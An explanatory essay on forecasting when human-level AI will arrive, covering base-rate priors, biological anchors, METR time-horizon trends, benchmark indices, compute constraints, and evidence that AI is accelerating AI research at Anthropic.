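Changing the start date affects the estimate less than one might expect. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, removes 44 years of failure from the count. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, that raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, cuts the chance to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age saw far less technical progress than a year now, and when Davidson weights the years accordingly, the chance rises to about 3%.

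### Why counting computing power brings the date forward

Calendar years are an odd unit for research, because a year in which 50,000 people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which 50 do. Davidson also tries counting in 1% increases in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and in 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. His estimated probability of AGI by 2036 rises with each change of unit.

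| Unit of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures rise because AI's inputs have grown faster than those of an ordinary field. Davidson takes ordinary growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, which doubles the total effort in about 16 years. He estimates that five doublings of computing power are worth about as much as one doubling of research effort. In 2021 he expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from under $5 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Together these changes imply between 11 and 21 doublings of computing power. At his five-to-one rate, 16 years of AI research would contain as many chances of success as 35 to 70 years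 of ordinary research.

That accounts for most of the increase, and the rest comes from the start date. For computing power, Davidson gives half the weight to a recent start, based on the argument that nobody could have built AGI before computers were roughly as powerful as a brain. If so, the failures of the 1960s are not evidence of how hard AGI is.

Davidson averaged over the three units and started with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimates for the chance of AGI were 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. He counts a system as AGI if it can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, even if it can't do physical work.

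One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" in AI research, let alone to give it a probability. AI research doesn't consist of separate attempts that are equally likely to produce AGI, but Davidson replies that his results don't depend on the trials being real. The trials are a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require, and someone could choose the same distribution directly. He also tested a version in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs. If the chance of success within the first century stays the same, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises slightly, from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%, because almost none of the first-century chance falls in the 1950s and 1960s in this version.

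Davidson himself lists a more damaging weakness, which is that the model takes no account of what AI can do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. As of December 2026, it probably makes them too low. In the calendar-year version, the six years in which developers released ChatGPT and agents able to finish day-long programming tasks count only as six more years without AGI, which lowers the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370.

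### Hanson's estimate from the rate of progress

At a 2012 conference, Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, compared the state of the art with what he remembered from two decades earlier. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to the main event. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that researchers had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. Colleagues at the conference roughly agreed.

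If 20 years cover 5% to 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years, which leaves 180 to 380 after the first 20. Hanson concluded more loosely that there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

He kept asking experts he met the same question, and by 2017 he had answers from 14 named people. The last column below assumes that each subfield keeps the pace its expert reported.

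| Subfield (expert) | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (Boi Faltings) | already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language (Claire Cardie) | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan) | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell) | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand (Thore Husfeldt) | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

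Hanson can get one date from these answers only if the subfields reach human level at about the same time, and it isn't obvious that they will. If human-level AI has to wait for the slowest of them, it arrives around the year 6000, but if it needs only four of these six, it arrives in about 2390. The calculation also assumes that each subfield advances separately, through the work of its own researchers, but large language models now translate, summarize, answer questions, explain their answers and write programs. Cardie's figure implied that language would reach human level in about 2093. A method that improved several subfields at once could make such a date wrong by decades, even if she judged the 20 years she was describing correctly.

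Assuming a constant pace also has a large effect. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance in its first 20 years and its pace doubles every 20 years from then on. It would finish in about 68 more years, compared with 380 at a constant pace. Some of Hanson's experts reported acceleration. Henry Kautz told him in 2016 that work on language had sped up over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault said the same about robotics. Others, including Francesca Rossi, saw a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts 44% of Hanson's respondents as reporting acceleration, compared with 67% in AI Impacts' larger 2016 survey of AI researchers.

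Respondents to that survey also estimated how much progress had been made so far, so their answers provide a check on Hanson's small sample. AI Impacts used the same method to turn each set of answers into a date.

| Whose answers | Years to human-level AI | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | 372 | 2392 |
| Survey respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 | 2162 |
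| All survey respondents | 36 | 2056 |
| Respondents describing deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |

The same arithmetic produces anything from three decades to nearly four centuries. Hanson prefers veterans because they watched the whole period. He also asks them to judge their field as people conceived of it 20 years earlier, because anyone can look back and draw a boundary around whatever went well. This is a sensible precaution against cherry-picking, but when the biggest advance comes from an approach that few people worked on 20 years ago, hardly anyone qualifies to report on it. The veterans' figure of 142 years may therefore be fair for the older subfields but a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

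In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson was asked for the year by which he gave AGI an even chance, and he replied that it probably won't be here until 2150. The article is undated but describes machines that write stories and make pictures from text, so he gave this answer after seeing what the new systems could do. According to AI Impacts' notes of an interview with him, he also thinks progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. If he is right about that, a medical funder could wait for clear signs that it is coming before changing plans.

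### Cotra's biological anchors

Human brains already do what AI companies want machines to do, so another approach is to estimate how much computation a brain needs and when companies will be able to afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

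The calculation starts with the brain's computing speed, measured in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. Davidson, who used some of the same figures, cites his colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate that a machine would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to match the brain on cognitive tasks.

A machine that fast would still know nothing, so the next step is to estimate the computation needed for training. Cotra had no direct way to do this and used several comparisons, which she called anchors. A person reaches the age of 30 after about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain does about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP in the course of growing up and learning. That is the low anchor. At the other extreme, a developer might have to repeat the work of evolution. Davidson gives Cotra's estimate for all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history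 as 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review of the forecast, puts it at 10⁴⁵.)

The anchors in between assume that a neural network about as powerful as a brain must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Training takes more computation when the plans are longer. A network learning to finish a sentence can be scored almost immediately, but one learning to run a year-long project might have to work through the whole year before it can be scored even once.

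Cotra divided her probability among these anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. This gave her a probability distribution for how much computation transformative AI would take.

The last step is to forecast how much computation developers can afford. That depends on how much money they will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how efficiently their algorithms use each FLOP. Multiplying the three gives "effective compute". A developer who spends twice as much, on chips that provide twice as many FLOP per dollar, with algorithms that need half as many FLOP, has eight times the effective compute. For each year, Cotra's model gives the probability that the effective compute developers can afford has passed the amount required.

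Her median was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In 2023 Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up AI research, and that change alone moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in these dates to an underestimate of growth in effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

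Cotra based this input mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because, unlike image recognition, it has no narrow, well-defined test that researchers can aim at directly. Later work found that measured progress in algorithms is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she should probably have raised the rate instead of lowering it. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

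The estimated arrival date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold would close it in 12. Cotra's model was more elaborate than this calculation and gave later dates. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

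The choice of anchor affected Cotra's estimate less than critics expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, didn't trust the anchors at all, and the comparison with evolution does look strange. But the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days, barely changes the result. That may show that averaging many rough guesses works, or Cotra may have been lucky.

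The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist came closer to the actual fault by arguing that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two guessed inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, added that Cotra had used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress, where a range would have been more honest. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

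### The anchors and today's training runs

GPT-3, whose training run was the largest as of September 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Astral Codex Ten's figures, the raw computing power used in the largest runs has grown 3.6-fold a year since then. Cotra had expected the same growth rate, but for effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. Six years at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though this extrapolation could be off by a factor of several.

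| Comparison | FLOP | Today's largest run, by this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A brain running for two weeks | 10²¹ | 650,000 times larger |
| Training GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | about 2,200 times larger |
| A brain's computation up to age 30 | 10²⁴ | 650 times larger |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 150 trillion times smaller |

At this rate, the largest training runs passed the age-30 anchor in about 2021. No human-level AI appeared, so a child must get far more out of each operation than the training methods of 2021 did. This result rules out only the bottom of Cotra's range. Today's runs are still more than 14 orders of magnitude below evolution's total, and the anchors alone don't show where in that gap human-level AI lies.

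In Davidson's cautious forecast, the computing power of the largest run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. If growth has continued at the extrapolated 3.6-fold a year, all of that increase happened by 2026. In his model, this would count as nearly 800 more failed trials, but further trials would also come much faster than he assumed, for as long as the growth lasts.

Forecasts based on computing power have generally moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that their central estimates now fall in the 2030s, compared with mid-century five years before.

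### What Cotra expects now

Cotra now works at METR and no longer relies on the anchors for her forecasts. In January 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that there was a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She put the chance of AI that beats the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost and speed, at 5%. In an interview summarized in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, she expected that in the early 2030s AI would become better than the best humans at any task a person can do remotely by computer.

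By March, Cotra thought her January forecasts for software had been much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that she no longer saw "any solid trend" that ruled out the automation of AI research soon, although she thought it much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. In November, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if AI's acceleration of its own development compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The word "naive" suggests that she doesn't fully accept this extrapolation.

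She has changed her mind less than the move from the 2050s to the early 2030s suggests, because the milestone also changed. AI could outperform every expert at computer-based work years before the world economy grew ten times as fast. Still, most of the move seems to reflect what AI systems have done since 2020.

Base rates are most useful when combined with evidence of that kind. Suppose a funder decides that AI as capable as today's would be ten times as likely to exist by now (an invented figure) if human-level AI were coming by 2040 than if it weren't. Laplace's 16% chance for 2040 then rises to 66%. Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about a 4% chance for 2040, which the same evidence raises to 28%. Two funders who agree completely about the evidence but start from different base rates could therefore still disagree about whether the Alzheimer's project is likely to finish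 first. Both would also have to allow a substantial chance, 34% or 72%, that human-level AI will not have arrived by 2040 and patients will still depend on the treatment.

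## Extrapolating measured trends

Updating a base rate requires evidence of what AI can do, and the most quoted evidence comes from METR. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and estimates the longest tasks each system can complete, measured by how long they take people. For the best systems, that length has doubled every few months since 2019. If it keeps doubling at this rate, AI will be able to complete programming tasks that take people a month or a year between 2028 and 2031, long before most survey estimates for human-level AI.

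### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. Each AI system tries every task six times.

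METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where h and b are the numbers that best fit the system's record. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The number b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t ÷ h)ᵇ equals 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If b is 1/2, it is a sixteenth.

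A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

An AI's success rate also varies widely between tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group, so a company that used GPT-5 for such work would still have needed people for about a third of it.

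### The readings so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. METR then estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its test, with more tasks, including longer ones. By then growth was faster. The podcast host Rob Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months (Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. But Ajeya Cotra warned on Planned Obsolescence against taking the twelve-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly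 everything in the test, and METR had few very long tasks to measure its limit.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, on November 20, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

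### From three hours to a working year

The Mythos reading is a convenient place to start an extrapolation. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, well inside the range that METR's tasks covered in May, and the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If D is the doubling time in months, the wait from May 2026 until AI reaches a target length is

D × log₂(target ÷ 3.1 hours)

| Target at 80% success | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
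|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |
| Working life (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | 59 months (April 2031) | 103 months (December 2034) |

The dates all start from the same measurement but span almost seven years. The difference comes entirely from two choices, and METR's data can inform only one of them, the doubling time.

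The choice of a month or a year as the target is arbitrary. A manager can split a year's project into month-long pieces, so AI with a one-month horizon might be able to do most of the work. But splitting the project well may be the hardest part, and may take the judgment of someone who has seen several such projects through. The 80% standard is arbitrary too. A hospital would probably want at least 99% reliability, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks.

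Errors in the starting point matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, and move the dates in the table by five to eight months. Wiblin raises a larger correction. The people METR times have never seen the code before, and someone who worked with it every day might need only a tenth of the time. Cutting the horizon to a tenth would push the dates back by 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower.

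The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. He couldn't test whether METR had stronger people on its harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks are longer than measured, and AI has progressed faster than the trend suggests.

However, equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the earlier growth required less improvement in ability than it seemed to. The jump from five hours to twelve in early 2026 was well beyond that range, so this effect doesn't explain the recent speed.

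It is harder to say whether the recent speed will last. *METR Time Horizons*, written when version 1.1 came out, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been using little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share, its computing power can't grow much faster than the total. The rate reported in November was a doubling every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

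### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizons cover only a narrow kind of work, and companies have put more effort into coding than into any other skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from about 40 benchmarks in many fields into one score. Wiblin prefers it to any other single number. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

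The acceleration may not extend to everything the index covers. Epoch AI found it in three measures, all weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, which tests models on machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

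A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software alone GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since moved to the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two and four other models tasks from the work of Epoch's own staff, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

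Anyone can extend the index's line to a score of 200, but nobody knows whether a system with that score, or one with 180, could replace an employee. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a deeper reason for doubt: no scale for AI has steps of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A steady rise in the index could therefore mean that ability is accelerating or slowing, depending on how much ability each point represents. METR measures horizons in hours, which people understand, but Fithian's results show that an hour isn't a fixed amount of ability either.

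### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tried to measure directly how well language models do ordinary work. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and had GPT-4 pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This produced 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models, from a pool of 41, answered each example. People with experience of the work scored the answers from 1 to 9 according to how they thought a manager would judge them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that.

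Across all the models, including old and small ones, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. For tasks from health practitioners' jobs, 65% of answers were usable, a little better than average. For tasks from scientists' jobs, 55% were, a little worse than average.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 7 percentage points lower. The same fit to METR's data gives a slope four times as steep. They tested whether errors in their task lengths or their lack of very short tasks could explain the difference, and concluded that both explanations were unlikely. They think the kind of work probably matters more. A longer program has more places for a subtle bug, and one is enough to make it fail its test, but a long report with a weak paragraph may still be usable.

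The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, the researchers estimate that by 2030 models will produce usable work on most of the tasks 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. They estimate a rate of 85% to 96% for work that matches an average worker's and 78% to 91% for work that beats it.

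Doubling times can also be misleading. In the same data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's horizons. But success hardly depends on task length in this study, so each doubling corresponds to a rise of only about two percentage points in the success rate. The failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to quote success rates.

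Even a system that succeeds at 97% of these tasks may not be able to do a whole job. If failures are independent, a system with a success rate of 88% would complete ten tasks in a row 28% of the time, and one with a rate of 97% would do so 74% of the time. The study also gave models everything they needed in the prompt and asked for no more than 700 words. It left out work that involves opening files, using other software or talking with colleagues. A model could do well on a nurse's handover note because the researchers had already supplied the observations that the nurse has to make. Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as it has.

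### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR has found several times that AI does worse on messier work. AI's success rate falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automated tests. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI is improving at designing tests, and METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet give a doubling time for judgment.

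The gap looks large inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. One extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real research tasks, which would make the real horizon about 12 minutes.

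That comparison depends on an aggressive extrapolation. Four months of growth from the Mythos reading, at the faster rate, gives about six hours by September, 31 times the internal figure. Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, when he compares the same models on both measures. A 31-fold gap is five doublings, which would take 20 to 35 months if real work followed the same trend. Naam argues that it doesn't, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

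Internal figures have their own weakness, which Naam's critics have raised with him: some staff requests may be impossible. If more than a fifth of requests at every length are impossible, no system can reach 80% success, and the horizon stays near zero however capable the AI becomes. METR's tasks avoid this problem because they are clear and solvable, but this also makes them less like real work. A medical funder has reason to give the internal figures more weight, because a drug programme rarely comes with an automatic test of whether each decision was right.

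### What the trends depend on

All these trends depend on rapid growth in computing power. Wiblin reports that the world's available computing power is tripling every year. To sustain that rate, companies have to spend more, get more computation for each dollar, or both.

The price of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate, tripling the supply each year requires spending to rise about 2.1-fold a year. AI companies and their suppliers are investing perhaps $600 billion in 2026, so by 2030 they would need to invest about $12 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the world now produces. Revenue could pay for part of the increase, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was on course to exceed $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. But Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing this fast for long, since Wiblin calculates that it would reach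 the size of the world economy in early 2028.

The cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. The stock of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Better designs can get more computation out of each machine, and factories can make a one-time switch from phone chips to AI chips.

Chips also need electricity, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI judged power and chip supply to be the tightest limits on training, but still expected them to allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is roughly 300 times larger than a rough estimate of today's largest run. If the largest runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, they will reach that size in about 2031. So the limits seem to allow the present trend to continue until around the end of the decade, but it may not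 continue after that.

Better algorithms have no such physical ceiling. But researchers find them partly by running experiments, which need the same scarce chips. Unless AI takes over much of the research, progress in algorithms may slow when growth in the supply of chips slows.

Suppose human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, and each tenfold increase in effective compute gives a 20% chance of producing it (an invented figure). If effective compute then grew more slowly, each tenfold increase would take longer, which would lower the chance of success in each later year.

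| What happens after 2030 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of arrival each year | Chance by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 10.7-fold | 21% | 90% |
| Spending stops rising | 4.3-fold | 13% | 76% |
| Spending stops rising and algorithms improve by only 30% a year | 1.9-fold | 6% | 45% |

The second and third rows assume that chips keep getting 30% cheaper each year. Under the first row, someone who doesn't see human-level AI by 2030 should still expect it soon. Under the third, it will more likely than not arrive after 2040. This is why many forecasts based on computing power put a large share of their probability on the next few years and spread the rest over a long tail.

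A slowdown could also decide whether AI can complete year-long drug projects before the Alzheimer's treatment is due in 2040. METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that AI's horizon in drug development is a thousand times shorter than in software (again an invented figure). Closing that gap takes ten more doublings. AI would then reach year-long drug projects by October 2032 if horizons double every four months, or August 2037 if they double every seven, both before the treatment is ready. But if they double every seven months until May 2031 and every fourteen months after that, the date moves to late 2043. For this funder, even a thousandfold gap matters less than whether the growth in computing power and algorithms continues through the 2030s.

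## What AI companies' own research shows

The shortest timelines come from people who think AI has begun to take over AI research, which could keep progress fast even if the supply of chips grows more slowly. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. If this help lets a company build a better model sooner, that model will help even more with the next one.

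The best evidence comes from inside the companies, so outsiders can't easily check it. In autumn 2026, METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of help from AI. Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027.

### Why the loop might speed up or run down

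Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. A more capable model does more research work. That work adds to the total research effort, which also includes the computing power used for experiments. More effort produces a more capable model. The loop can weaken at any step. A model might score better on tests without being much more useful to researchers, researchers might lack the chips to test all their ideas, or the easy improvements might run out.

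Progress accelerates if AI speeds up research faster than improvements become harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build its next generation of AI, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast (all figures in this example are invented). If each generation needs 1.3 times as much research as the one before, the tenth takes about three months and all ten take less than six years. With the same speedup, if each needs 1.7 times as much research, the tenth takes about three years and all ten take nearly 19. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think the first case is closer to the truth. Among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, the academics were more sceptical.

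### What a faster researcher is worth

A researcher might spend ten days writing the code for an experiment and then ten days waiting for it to run. If an AI assistant makes her 1.7 times as productive, she writes the code in just under six days, but the experiment still takes ten. She finishes in about 16 days instead of 20, so she completes the project only 1.26 times as fast.

She can do a bit better than this by using the time she saves to choose her experiments more carefully. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, allows for that in a simple model, which Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies to Anthropic:

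rate of software progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power for experiments⁰·⁴⁵

If labor becomes 1.7 times as productive and computing power grows as usual, software progress speeds up by 1.7⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.34 times. Overall progress speeds up by less, because models also improve when companies train them on more chips, and faster research doesn't supply those. The table assumes that software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress, roughly the share that Tadepalli's worked figures imply.

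| Speedup of research labor | Speedup of software progress | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.55 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Cotra runs the same kind of calculation backwards. With slightly different assumptions, she finds that doubling overall progress takes a labor speedup of four to nine times. That is enough only at the start, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after some months the company needs still more labor to keep up the new pace. She guesses that the required speedup is now about ten times, as if Anthropic's researchers lived through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

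Anyone who says AI has doubled the pace of progress is therefore making a very strong claim about how much it helps its users.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on it since August 12. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including training methods, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR described this access as unprecedented. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

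The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The acceleration in Epoch AI's index began in 2024, early in METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, the recent doubling in their rate of improvement came on top of that earlier acceleration.

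METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but they saw "signs of life".

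The doubling is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The 1.4 estimate probably deserves a good deal of weight in forecasts of when any company will reach human-level AI.

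Readers can't check the 80% guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say where Anthropic had cut something. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

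METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

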